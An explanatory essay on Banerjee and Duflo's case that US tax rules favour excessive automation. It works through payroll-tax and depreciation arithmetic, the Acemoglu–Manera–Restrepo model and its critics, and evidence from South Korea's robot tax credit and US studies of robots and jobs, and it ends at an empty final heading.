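# Abhijit Banerjee's case that tax policy pushes firms toward excessive automation

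## The argument: private savings and social costs

Economists call automation excessive when firms replace workers with machines in tasks where the cost to society exceeds the gain. A firm can still profit from this because it looks at its own costs, which can differ from society's. Tax is one reason they differ. In the United States, an employer pays tax on a worker's wages but no such tax on a machine, so the machine can be cheaper for the firm even when it uses more resources than the worker did.

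Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo (2019) made this case to general readers in *Good Economics for Hard Times*. They are professors of economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founders of J-PAL, a poverty research centre. They shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Michael Kremer for their experiments on ways to reduce global poverty. Automation in rich countries is not their field of research, and here they rely heavily on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

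The argument appears in the seventh chapter of *Good Economics for Hard Times*, "Player Piano", named after Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel about a society where machines do most of the work. Banerjee and Duflo do not object to automation as such. A machine that does a job far more cheaply than a person lowers prices, customers buy more, and the firm or its suppliers hire people for other tasks. A machine that is barely cheaper displaces just as many workers but does very little to lower prices or create other jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this second case so-so automation. According to Anwesha Das's 2020 review of the book for the Reserve Bank of India, Banerjee and Duflo argue that automation too unproductive to generate new businesses and jobs reduces employment and wages, above all in manufacturing and among people with little education. Das also relays their two health care examples. New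 equipment that helps patients recover at home after surgery saves money and creates jobs, while an algorithm that approves insurance claims destroys jobs.

In autumn 2018, Banerjee and Duflo asked ten thousand Americans questions that the University of Chicago's business school had already asked a panel of about forty leading economists. The public was more likely than the economists to expect robots and AI to cause widespread unemployment, and much less likely to expect them to create enough wealth to compensate those who lose out.

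### The three tax rules

The first rule is the payroll tax, which employers pay on wages but not on robots. An American employer pays 6.2 percent of each worker's wages, up to a yearly ceiling, towards Social Security, the public pension system, and 1.45 percent towards Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The total is 7.65 percent, and workers pay the same share out of their wages.

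Accelerated depreciation lets a firm deduct a machine's price from its taxable profit faster than the machine wears out. Each dollar deducted saves the firm 21 cents in federal corporate income tax. Firms deduct wages in the year they pay them, but ordinary accounting spreads the price of a machine over its life. Full expensing, called 100 percent bonus depreciation in US law, lets the firm deduct the whole price in the year of purchase. For a $100,000 machine with a five-year life, evenly spread deductions cut the firm's tax by $4,200 a year, or $21,000 in all. Full expensing saves the same $21,000 in the first year, and at 5 percent interest, getting the money earlier is worth about $1,900. When the book came out, a 2017 tax law allowed full expensing for most equipment.

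Lastly, a firm that borrows to buy the machine may deduct the interest on the loan. Combined with full expensing, this can make a worthless project profitable. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 for a machine that will bring in $106,000 a year later and then be scrap, and that lenders charge 6 percent. Before tax, the project exactly breaks even. Full expensing saves the firm $21,000 at once, so it needs to borrow only $79,000. A year later it owes $22,260 in tax on its revenue and $83,740 to the lender, which adds up to $106,000. The project still exactly breaks even, so full expensing alone has not changed the decision. But if the firm may also deduct the $4,740 of interest, its tax falls by $995, and a machine that was not worth buying now turns a profit. (US law caps the interest that larger firms can deduct, which limits the effect.)

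That arithmetic helps clarify a disagreement over what to call a subsidy. Free Market Alternative's *Problems When Automation Is Subsidized* (2019) lists both the payroll tax gap and accelerated depreciation among the "tax subsidies to robots". The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* describes full expensing as relief from a bias in the tax code that discourages investment. The Tax Foundation's description is more accurate when a firm buys a machine with its own funds, because full expensing then removes a tax without adding a subsidy. The firm receives a subsidy if it borrows to buy the machine and deducts the interest as well.

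### A worked example

A worker earns $50,000 a year, and the employer pays another $3,825 in payroll tax, so the job costs the employer $53,825. A machine could do the same job for $52,000 a year, including purchase, upkeep and financing.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wage, or yearly cost of the machine | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 |
| Cost to the firm | $53,825 | $52,000 |
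| Cost to the firm after deducting it from taxable profit | $42,522 | $41,080 |
| Resources the job uses | $50,000 | $52,000 |

The firm saves $1,825 a year by automating, but the job now takes $52,000 worth of equipment, electricity and engineers' time instead of $50,000 worth of labour. The payroll tax doesn't count as a resource because it only moves money from the firm to the government. The firm gains $1,825 and the government loses $3,825, so together they are $2,000 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whom Free Market Alternative quotes, describe the general case the same way, with the firm substituting capital for labour "even when this is not socially cost-saving".

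Any machine that costs between $50,000 and $53,825 a year gives this result. Below $50,000, the machine saves resources as well as money, and above $53,825, the firm keeps the worker. The employer's payroll tax therefore changes the decision only when the machine and the worker cost nearly the same. It cannot explain why a firm would replace someone with a machine at half the price, and the machines it does lead firms to adopt are almost necessarily so-so ones.

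The bias in this example comes from the payroll tax, not from depreciation. The firm deducts wages and payroll tax at once, and full expensing lets it deduct the machine at once too, so the corporate tax reduces both costs by the same 21 percent and doesn't change which is lower. If the firm had to spread the deduction for the machine over many years, the corporate tax would make the machine more expensive and cancel part of the payroll tax's effect. Accelerated depreciation removes that offset. Deductible interest also favours the machine. If the firm pays $2,000 a year in interest on a loan for the machine, the deduction saves it another $420, and the machine's after-tax advantage grows from $1,442 to $1,862.

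The $2,000 figure is based on valuing the worker's time at the $50,000 wage. If the worker soon finds another job with an employer who also pays $53,825 for the work, that time is worth $53,825 to the economy, the government gets its payroll tax back, and a $52,000 machine leaves society $1,825 better off. If the worker wanted to stay and finds no other job, the time is worth less than $50,000 and the loss is larger than $2,000. The tax argument therefore holds only to the extent that displaced workers do not move quickly into equally good jobs.

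Banerjee and Duflo think that many workers who lose their jobs do not move to find new ones. In a joint interview about their book with the writer Andy Fitch, they pointed out that about 7 percent of Americans moved to another county each year in the 1950s, and fewer than 4 percent do so now. Most workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition stayed where they were while the local economy declined, and many of them stopped looking for work. People stay because of friends and family, and because moving can mean starting again at the bottom at 40. This evidence comes from trade, and it applies to automation only if the lost jobs are as concentrated in particular towns as the factory jobs were.

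The example also leaves out most of the tax system, including the worker's half of the payroll tax and the income tax. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo have estimated effective tax rates for the whole system. These rates measure the share of the return to labour or capital that goes to tax after all deductions and credits. Conversable Economist's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation Over Jobs* (2020) gives their estimates as 25.5 to 33.5 percent for labour and about 5 percent for software and equipment after the 2017 reform.

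### Reasons that would survive a tax reform

Banerjee and Duflo also describe motives for automation that have nothing to do with tax. Robots do not take maternity leave or protest pay cuts in a recession. Market power can also encourage automation, because a firm without strong rivals does not have to keep inventing things that customers want. "If it innovates at all, this typically involves cutting labor costs," the two told Fitch, adding that the burden falls on the displaced workers and on the society that has to support them. They were discussing Thomas Philippon's book *The Great Reversal*, which links rising market concentration in the United States to weaker innovation. They gave no figure for "typically", and the remark is better read as a hypothesis about monopolies than as a finding.

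Not every such motive leads to excessive automation. If a machine produces more because it never misses a shift, society gets the extra output too. Automation can be excessive when the firm's saving is someone else's loss. Acemoglu has studied a case of this kind, which MIT Economics describes in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*. Managers may adopt a technology, such as call-center software, that lowers productivity but raises profit, because it cuts the wage bill by more than the firm loses. Firms would have this motive even if the tax code treated labor and machines equally.

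Banerjee's second claim is broader than any of these motives. When a firm dismisses someone, the worker and the state each bear part of the cost, which the firm has no reason to count. Economists call this an externality, and the standard example is a factory that pollutes a river for free. In an October 2019 interview with the *Hindustan Times*, which The Business Standard reprinted as *Social benefit not same as private gain*, Banerjee said, "We don't like people being unemployed, but private companies don't care." The interviewer had noted that the book treats the money going into machine learning as a distraction from more important inventions, and asked whether private firms would pick the wrong inventions if they led research. Banerjee thought there was a good case that they would, since a company will replace an employee whenever a machine is cheaper. He brought up tax as a remedy,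 citing South Korea as the first country to charge firms for replacing people, but did not say in that answer that existing tax rules cause the problem.

The two claims are distinct, though both conclude that firms buy too many machines. Suppose the worker in the example costs the firm $50,000 because there is no payroll tax, and the machine costs $49,000. No tax now favours the machine, but the firm still saves $1,000 a year by buying it. If the worker then spends months without a job, draws benefits and takes lower pay afterwards, the cost to the worker and the state can easily exceed the firm's saving. An even tax code would not remove that cost. If displacing workers imposed no such costs, there would be no case for a special charge on machines beyond correcting the tax gap.

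Acemoglu (2021) makes the same distinction in an article for the International Monetary Fund. His first reason for believing that automation is excessive is that employers ignore the social upheaval caused by job losses, especially the loss of good jobs. He then turns to other forces that speed up automation, including the strategies of leading American companies.

### From robots to AI

Banerjee uses the second claim when he talks about AI. In *AI 'work-free society' may not be happier, says Banerjee of MIT*, an interview for the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, Takami (2024) asked him how serious a threat AI was to employment. Banerjee pointed to India's outsourcing industry, which does office work for foreign clients, and to medical transcription in particular. He said some of the adjustment would come through lower pay, but he expected many of those jobs to go in the end and could not tell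 how many of the workers would learn to use AI in some better job. He did not mention tax, which would hardly have been relevant, since an American hospital that sends its transcription to a contractor in India pays no US payroll tax on the transcriber. The book's tax argument therefore does not apply to these workers, though the argument about social cost does.

He also told Takami why he thinks money cannot fully make up for losing a job. A former student of his ran an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where people preferred a smaller sum that they had to work for to a larger one for doing nothing. He mentioned a similar result from Uganda, and the rise in opioid deaths in parts of the United States where jobs had disappeared. If he is right, the harm from losing a job is greater than either the lost income or the unemployment benefit that the state pays.

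By June 2026, Banerjee was describing the losses as under way. He told the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani that software salaries in India had gone flat, partly because AI increasingly writes the code, and he was pessimistic about accountants and junior animators (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). Shamani asked about reports that China would make it illegal to replace workers with AI. Banerjee was sympathetic, again because of the costs that fall on others when a firm dismisses a worker. He said the state has to support the worker until the next job, and the worker may have to sell the car, leave the apartment and move the children to a worse school. He argued that a firm that can raise its profit by 5 percent by firing someone should have to give some weight to the life it ruins.

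Shamani pressed Banerjee on whether firms should keep people who are less efficient than the technology. Banerjee conceded that if a machine does a job much better, perhaps the machine should do it. But where the machine is "only 5% better", he doubted that the gain would justify the cost to society. This is the so-so automation described in the 2019 book, but here his concern is social cost rather than the tax code. His position is more cautious than a rule against replacing workers, because it allows automation that brings large improvements.

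Banerjee named no figure for the social cost, but his 5 percent implies one. If a machine is 5 percent cheaper than a worker paid $50,000, it saves $2,500 a year. Ten years of that saving is worth about $19,300 today at 5 percent interest. Replacing the worker is a loss for society only if the dismissal costs the worker and the state more than that, after subtracting what the worker goes on to earn elsewhere. It probably doesn't if the worker finds similar work within a few weeks. But when Banerjee discussed the American towns that lost their industry to Chinese imports, he had in mind people aged 46, 53 or 57 who had spent their whole lives in one place. At $50,000 a year, such a worker would lose more than $19,300 in pay after five months without a job.

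## Measuring the tax gap between workers and machines

A few months after the book came out, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated the size of the bias for the US tax system as a whole. They estimated the effective tax rates and built a model of the economy to work out which rates would be best and how many jobs the actual rates eliminate.

### The effective tax rates

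The labour rate of 25.5 percent measures the gap between what an employer spends on a worker and what the worker gets out of it. Most of the gap comes from payroll tax and income tax. Payroll tax is 15.3 percent of wages, including the employer's and worker's halves, and all of it is counted even though part of it earns the worker a pension. Income tax averages about 10 percent for the bottom 95 percent of earners. Health insurance and other benefits are untaxed, but workers value a dollar of them at only about 65 cents, so the other 35 cents is counted as a tax too. The higher figure of 33.5 percent also includes the benefits people lose when they take a job. The government spends about $4,900 a year on someone out of work, or 8 percent of average pay.

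The capital tax rate is the share of a machine's earnings that goes to all taxes, including those investors pay. If the machine earns 5 percent a year and investors keep 4.5 percent, the rate is 10 percent. For software and equipment, the rate was about 20 percent in 2000, about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous depreciation allowances explain about half of the fall.

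The labour tax rate applies to everything the employer pays, while the capital tax rate applies only to the machine's return after depreciation. On the paper's figures, a $100,000 machine loses about $14,800 of its value in a year, and its investors require a return of about $4,400. A 10 percent capital tax adds about $480 to that cost, and a 5 percent tax adds about $230, so halving the rate makes the machine only 1.3 percent cheaper to use. Like the employer's payroll tax in the worked example, the capital tax can change a firm's decision only when the choice between worker and machine is already close.

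The 5 percent figure applies to the years of full expensing, from 2018 to 2022. The 2017 law then cut the first-year deduction by 20 percentage points a year, to 40 percent of the price in 2025, and would have ended bonus depreciation in 2027. Instead, a law signed on 4 July 2025 made 100 percent bonus depreciation permanent for property acquired after 19 January 2025 (EY, 2025).

The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives newer estimates of the capital rate. For corporations, the 2025 law cut the rate from 10.8 to 3.3 percent on equipment and from 20.2 to 1.8 percent on off-the-shelf software. Judging by these estimates, the 5 percent that the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives as today's rate is probably a little too high, although the method differs somewhat from that of Acemoglu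 and colleagues. The labour rate has probably changed little, because the 2025 law kept the 2017 income tax cuts and did not change payroll tax rates.

Technology companies have made heavy use of the new rules. Corporate tax payments have plunged while profits soared, and Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, cites AI spending as a big reason because chips and data centres qualify for the tax breaks. But a company that replaces clerks with an AI service usually rents the service and deducts the fee at once, as it would wages. It gains from bonus depreciation only if the data centre's owner passes the saving on, but the payroll tax gap still applies in full.

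### When a firm automates

In the model, production consists of many tasks, and a firm can use either people or machines for each. The tasks are ranked by how well machines do them compared with people. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine $60. The firm automates every task in which the machine works at least twice as fast as the worker. If a tax cut lowers the machine's cost to $57, the firm also automates tasks in which the machine is between 1.9 and 2 times as fast. At the new cut-off, a task costs the same whether a person or a machine does it, so automating the last task saves the firm almost nothing, which makes it so-so automation by definition.

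The model also assumes that employment would be too low even without taxes. Wages are higher than the least that workers would accept, because of bargaining or because firms pay extra to motivate their staff, and some people who want a job at the going wage can't get one. The authors put this friction at 15 percent of the wage, based on studies that estimate that people's earnings fall permanently by 5 to 25 percent after they lose a job.

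Tax leaves the worker 74.5 cents of each dollar an employer pays. Labor-market friction adds to the gap, since the worker would have accepted 15 percent less than that, or about 63 cents. When a job at the margin disappears, the worker and the government together lose the other 37 cents. The model therefore includes one part of Banerjee's argument about social cost, the worker's own loss, but leaves out the harm to families and communities because that harm is harder to quantify.

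### The best taxes, and the second best

The best tax rates are those that raise a given revenue with the least harm to people's welfare. For capital, the formula is

t / (1 − t) = m / e

and for labour it is

t / (1 − t) = m / e − f × (1 − m)

Here t is the tax rate, f is the friction, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the government's need for revenue. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people supply more capital or labour when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 percent. The tax should be lower when supply responds more strongly, and the labour tax should be lower still because of friction.

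The authors set e at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour, and their results imply that m is about 0.236. For capital, 0.236 divided by 0.65 is 0.363, which corresponds to a tax of 26.65 percent. For labour, 0.236 divided by 0.7 is 0.337, and subtracting 0.115 for the friction leaves about 0.22, which corresponds to a tax of 18.22 percent. Without the friction, the two rates would be nearly equal. The authors find that even then, the actual system would tax labour too heavily and capital too lightly.

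When labor and capital are taxed at the best rates, automation does not need a separate tax. The prices firms pay for workers and machines then reflect what each is worth to society, so a firm that picks the cheaper one also makes the right choice for society. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this result in 1971. The result requires the labor market friction to be the same in every task, so it does not cover firms that automate particular jobs to avoid paying high wages.

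If Congress cannot change the tax rates on labor and capital, a tax on automation can help. When a machine does a task 1 percent more cheaply than a person, giving the task back to a person wastes 1 cent for every dollar spent on it, while each extra job is worth 37 cents per dollar of pay to the worker and the government. An automation tax returns such tasks to people and leaves machines the tasks they do much more cheaply. A higher tax also returns tasks where the machine saves 5 or 10 percent, and the waste grows until it equals the benefit. At the tax rates of the 2010s, the best automation tax is 10.15 percent, which means that firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 percent. In the worked example, the machine would have to cost less than about $48,400 a year to replace a worker who costs the firm $53,825.

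All this assumes that cost is what holds firms back from automating. The authors note that if technology is the limit instead, the last task to be automated may bring a large gain, and the argument for restraining automation can fail. This matters for the MIT Stone Center's use of the 2020 results in the debate on AI, because when a new AI model makes it possible to automate a task for the first time, the saving may be far more than 10 percent.

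### Jobs gained and what they cost

The full reform, which moves from the tax rates of the 2010s to the best ones, would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The automation tax alone would raise employment by 1.14 percent and the labour share by 1.93 points. It would reduce automation nearly as much as the full reform but create less than a third as many jobs. Most of the full reform's added jobs therefore seem to come from making work pay better rather than from having fewer machines. The welfare gains are small, at 0.38 percent of consumption for the full reform and 0.09 percent for the automation tax.

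Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) gives different figures because it summarises a conference draft, in which the best labour tax was 9 percent and the gain in employment 6.5 percent. The best labour tax doubled between the draft and the published version, so these results are not reliable to the second decimal place.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compared the tax cuts that Congress passed after 2000 with other ways of spending the money. Every reform in the table starts from the 2000 tax rates of 25.5 percent on labour and 20 percent on capital. All of them cost the same revenue except the second, which costs about 50 percent more.

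| Reform | Employment | Cost per added job |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax cut to 10 percent (actual, by the mid-2010s) | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| Capital tax cut to 5 percent (actual, including the 2017 law) | +1.47% | $169,857 |
| Labour tax cut to 21.09 percent | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Capital tax cut to 8.58 percent, with an automation tax of 11.42 percent | +2.43% | $67,316 |
| Labour tax cut to 18.22 percent, capital tax raised to 26.65 percent | +5.06% | $32,378 |

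Even in this model, cutting taxes on machines created jobs, so repealing bonus depreciation alone would eliminate some. Most of the employment gain comes from using the revenue to cut taxes on labour, and anyone who cites the paper only as a case against tax breaks for machines leaves that out.

The fourth row also distinguishes a tax on automation from a tax on capital. When labour taxes cannot fall, the best policy in the model is to tax newly automated tasks and make capital cheaper everywhere else. A better welding robot on a line that already uses robots displaces nobody, and it lowers the cost of the car, which raises demand for the people who do the remaining work.

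### Whether full expensing is a subsidy

In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, the Tax Foundation's response to this research, Watson defends full expensing as equal treatment for machines and wages. The corporate tax does treat them equally under full expensing, as in the worked example, but wages are also subject to payroll and personal income taxes. When a corporation expenses a machine and buys it with shareholders' money, only the shareholders owe tax on the return, and the Congressional Research Service puts the resulting rate at 9.3 percent for equipment and 7.8 percent for software. Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, argues on these grounds that expensing favours capital over labour within the federal tax system as a whole.

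If the corporation borrows the money, the tax rate is −21.2 percent for equipment and −23.3 percent for software. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* warns that this subsidy encourages companies to build AI data centres with debt and adds to financial risk. With the usual mix of about one-third debt and two-thirds equity, equipment still bears a small positive tax. But the incentive to automate depends on the gap between that tax and the one on labour, which is wide whether or not the tax treatment of equipment counts as a subsidy.

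Estimates of the cost of expensing also depend on what it is compared with. Brosy, in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, cites an official figure of $363 billion over ten years for permanent bonus depreciation, measured against the law at the time. Batchelder puts the cost of expensing at about $2 trillion because she compares it with deductions that roughly match assets' actual loss of value.

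Watson also cites Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that taxes on capital were higher than taxes on labour during the 20th century and only slightly lower in 2018. These average rates include tax on profits from old investments, but a firm choosing between a worker and a new machine cares about the tax on that machine. Watson draws this distinction himself when he points out that full expensing cuts the tax on a break-even investment to zero. The distinction weakens his use of the averages.

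His better argument is that taxing the ordinary return on investment reduces investment and, in time, wages. In the Tax Foundation's own model, permanent bonus depreciation and the immediate deduction of research costs would together create 230,000 jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues would agree that these measures would create some jobs, but they claim that a payroll tax cut of the same size would create several times as many as a cut in capital taxes.

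### How strongly saving responds to tax

The result depends heavily on the elasticity of 0.65 for capital. If people save much less when the government taxes their returns, a high capital tax shrinks the stock of machines and buildings, and workers lose too. In the appendix to the working paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, raising the elasticity to 1 changes the best rates to 20.83 percent on capital and 20.97 percent on labour, cuts the gain in employment from 4.02 to 2.18 percent, and lowers the best automation tax to 6.76 percent.

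Eric Zwick, one of two economists whose comments were published with the paper, thought most economists would expect a higher number. He cited a study of early bonus depreciation that put it between 6 and 14. Robert Hall said in the discussion that he found any value below 1 extremely low. Acemoglu replied that capital may respond strongly in single firms, but that the total depends on how much households save, and that the best studies find about 0.7.

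Under the formulas, the tax rates of the 2010s would have been optimal if the elasticity were about 2.8, and the 5 percent rate after 2017 would be optimal if it were about 5.9. The studies of household saving that the authors rely on give long-run values of 0.58 to 1.15, or up to 1.9 for the very wealthy if returns are high. On that evidence the tax system does favour machines, though perhaps by much less than the headline figures suggest, while at Zwick's values of 6 to 14 it does not.

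The household studies are a weak guide here because they cover taxes on the wealth of people living in places such as Denmark and the Netherlands. A tax on machines in the United States also falls on foreign investors, who can build the factory somewhere else. Lawrence Katz, the other commentator, therefore suspected that the true elasticity was at the high end of the paper's range or above it.

Zwick also asked why the model had a friction for labour but none for capital, even though many studies describe firms that can't borrow enough. When the authors added an equal friction for capital, the gain in employment fell to 2.98 percent and the gain in welfare fell by about half, to 0.20 percent.

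Both commentators doubted that a government could run an automation tax. It can tax software differently from buildings, but it cannot easily identify which software replaces people, and firms would relabel their purchases. Katz added that a technology can look so-so to the first firms that use it and still change the economy later. Self-driving lorries might save hauliers little at first, then make long-distance transport so cheap that new markets and local delivery jobs appear. Acemoglu accepted that the practical side needed more thought, but said that cutting both the tax breaks for capital and the payroll tax would still help if an automation tax proved unworkable.

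### What the model takes for granted

Economists calibrate a model by choosing its numbers from other research so that it matches known facts, in this case a labour share of 56 percent. A calibrated model can show that an argument is consistent and how large an effect would be if the inputs are right, but not that firms behave as the model assumes. Acemoglu and colleagues inferred how much firms automate in response to a tax change, rather than observing it directly. They used the midpoint of an estimated range, in which the labour share falls by 0.83 to 1.67 percentage points in the long run when capital becomes 10 percent cheaper.

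Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told the authors he was disappointed not to see more direct evidence. Tax rates differ between countries, industries and types of investment, and he expected those differences to show up in the technologies firms choose.

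## What happened when taxes changed and when people lost work

The most direct evidence of the kind Blanchard wanted comes from South Korea. Since 2002, firms there have been able to subtract part of the price of automated equipment, such as industrial robots, from their tax bills. Until 2017, this tax credit was worth 7 percent of the price for small firms, 5 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large ones. In 2018, a new government cut it to 3 percent for medium-sized firms and 1 percent for large ones, but left it at 7 percent for small firms. Banerjee cited this cut as a charge for replacing people, although it only reduced a subsidy.

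### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) treated the cut as a natural experiment because it made automation more expensive for some firms but not others. The credit rates above come from the full version of their study, the first chapter of Braun's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026). ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank critical of robot taxes, says the credit for large firms was cut from 7 to 3 percent, which is twice the actual cut.

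For a medium-sized firm buying a $100,000 machine, Braun puts the value of all deductions and credits at $24,459 before the reform and $22,459 after it. The machine's cost after tax therefore rose by only about 2.6 percent, but Korean industries installed 30.2 percent fewer robots a year after the reform, relative to the same industries in Japan. (The chapter's introduction gives 28 percent, the figure that ITIF repeats.) This comparison uses figures for 2014 to 2021 from the International Federation of Robotics, which collects sales data from robot makers. Within Korea, installations fell most in industries where many firms had lost part of their credit.

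Purchases dropped by more than 11 percent for each 1 percent rise in cost. This strongly supports the premise that taxes affect automation, though the effect may be suspiciously large. Korean installations began to fall in 2017, when the government announced the cut to the automation credit, even though the announcement gave firms a reason to buy sooner. The government also reduced tax credits for safety equipment and for large firms' research, so the firms that lost part of the automation credit had other reasons to invest less.

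Company accounts raise the same doubt. They don't list robots separately, so the estimate covers all fixed investment in about 2,500 firms. The affected firms cut their investment by 2.8 percent of total assets compared with similar firms that kept the full credit, while the average firm in the sample invested only about 6 percent of its assets. Yet Kang, Lee and Quach (2024), as summarised by Braun, found from tax returns that only almost 25 percent of large firms and about 5 percent of small ones used the credit. A two-point cut in a credit that most firms didn't claim can hardly have removed nearly half of normal investment. The other tax changes probably account for part of the fall.

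The authors also split the firms by age and size, because older and larger firms usually find it easier to borrow.

| Change relative to similar firms that kept the credit | All affected firms | Older, larger firms | Younger, smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, as a share of assets | −2.8 points | no clear change | −5.0 to −5.5 points |
| Employees | +2.0% (may be chance) | +4.4% | +1.9% (may be chance) |
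| Wage bill | −0.3% (may be chance) | +1.3% (may be chance) | −0.4% (may be chance) |
| Operating profit | +6.2% (weak evidence) | +18.6% | +3.3% (may be chance) |

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper by Holtmann and colleagues, affected firms hired more people. In the full results, this is clear only for the older and larger firms. Their increase was 4.4 percent, against 1.9 percent for the other group, but the margins of error are about 4 and 5 points, so the two figures are not reliably different. The wage bill of the older and larger firms hardly changed, so the new hires were probably low paid. Kang, Lee and Quach found something similar in firms with annual revenue of roughly $40 million to $150 million, where employment rose by 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell.

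South Korea also raised its minimum wage by about 16 percent in 2018, a change that burdens small firms most. If this led small firms to hire fewer people, larger firms would seem to have hired more by comparison, even if the smaller credit had not affected them.

The authors read the rise in profit as a sign that the old credit had led firms to buy machines that were not worth their price. That would be direct evidence of too much automation, but the rise is too large to explain this way. A 5 percent credit can make it profitable to buy a machine that would otherwise lose a few percent of its price. Avoiding such losses could not raise operating profit by almost 19 percent.

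### Tax breaks and jobs in the United States

In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) studied bonus depreciation, a tax break Congress introduced in 2001. It is worth more when a firm would otherwise have to deduct a machine's cost slowly, and tax rules set the pace largely by industry. Firms deduct equipment for cutting timber over five years and for making pulp and paper over seven, so the tax break can be worth more to a paper maker than to a timber cutter buying the same machine. They used confidential Census data to follow the same factories from 1997 to 2011, and compared the third that gained most from the tax break with the rest.

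The factories that gained most raised their yearly investment by 15.8 percent relative to the others. By 2011, their capital stock had grown by 7.8 percent and their workforce by 9.5 percent, also relative to the others. Employment grew most among production workers, the people most exposed to machines, at 11.5 percent. Average pay fell by 2.7 percent because the factories now employed more young and less educated people. Productivity did not rise. American manufacturing was losing jobs throughout this period, so some of the relative gain in employment consists of jobs that would otherwise have disappeared.

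A different tax break led small firms to cut routine jobs. Section 179 of the tax code lets small businesses deduct the cost of equipment and software immediately, up to a yearly limit that Congress raised from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010. Some states adopted the higher limits for their own taxes and others did not. Large firms could hardly use the rule in any state. In *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, Tuzel and Zhang (2021) therefore compared small firms across states and checked the result against large firms in the same states. They found that small firms in states with higher limits hired skilled workers immediately and cut routine jobs up to two years later.

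The 2018 draft by Tuzel and Zhang measures this using records from 1.2 million workplaces. When a state raised its limit by $250,000, eligible firms increased their computers by 1.7 percent and their skilled staff by about 3.5 percent. They cut routine jobs, such as bank teller and assembly line jobs, by 6 percent. Total employment hardly changed. A British tax allowance for computers and communications equipment had a similar effect on skilled work. Paul Gaggl and Greg Wright found in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do* (2015) that the equipment mainly complemented non-routine mental work, and that inequality within firms grew.

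The two American results are compatible because cheaper machines reduce the labour needed for each product but also let a firm sell more and hire. Suppose a factory with 100 workers buys machines that let it make each product with 4 percent less labour. If sales then grow by 10 percent, the factory needs about 106 workers, but if they grow by 2 percent, it needs only about 98. Curtis and colleagues estimate that growth in output explains 90 percent of the gain in production jobs. They also find that factory equipment and production workers complement each other, presumably because the equipment needs operators. A computer in a small firm's office is more likely to take over a clerk's work without raising sales much.

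Industrial robots made up less than 0.3 percent of equipment investment worldwide in the years that Curtis and colleagues studied. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that bonus depreciation as a whole destroyed factory jobs, but weak evidence about robots. Job gains were larger in industries more likely to adopt robots, which a critic of automation would not expect. Banerjee and Duflo's criticism is poorly targeted because the tax break they object to covers all machines, most of which don't seem to replace workers.

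Evidence from Europe does not support Banerjee's case either. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) reports no sign that changes in European tax systems drove excessive automation.

### Robots and local employment

The second premise is that a lost job costs society more than it saves the firm. This is false if displaced workers soon find equally good work, so the first test is whether employment falls where robots spread.

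Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the effect of robots on work in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), and Banerjee and Duflo used an earlier draft of the paper. They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and followed them from 1990 to 2007. Robots spread much faster in some industries, such as car making, so places that already specialised in those industries were more exposed. To separate the effect of robots from that of other events in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how fast each industry adopted robots in Europe. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In an area with 160,000 adults, 100,000 of them employed, 100 robots would eliminate about 320 jobs. Other kinds of capital did not have the same effect, which fits the factory evidence from bonus depreciation.

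Studies of individual firms often find that employment rises after firms adopt robots. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, found that a Japanese tax credit led eligible firms to adopt more robots, and that firms employed more people one to three years after adopting them. Findings on South Korean firms are mixed. A Bank of Korea paper on 8,771 companies, described in the Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, found that employment growth was about 2 percent lower at firms that introduced robots. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that robots raised employment but not output per worker.

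Firms that buy robots were often about to grow anyway, which makes such comparisons hard to trust. Even if a robot helps its owner expand, the owner may take customers from rivals that employ more people. The rivals then shed workers, and a study of the owner alone misses those losses. A local labour market includes at least some of the rivals, which is a good reason to give the local studies more weight. But an earlier study, which shares three authors with the bonus depreciation study, found that the policy raised employment across local labour markets too. Robots and subsidised equipment in general seem to have affected local employment differently, as they did employment in factories.

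The American result did not recur in Germany, where Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced factory employment but business services added enough jobs to make up for it. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a new occupation, and the burden fell on young people whom factories did not hire. Few Germans therefore suffered the loss Banerjee describes, in which a middle-aged worker is dismissed in a town without other jobs. The social harm from a robot depends a great deal on whether the firm dismisses workers or only stops hiring.

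### The experiment in the refugee camps

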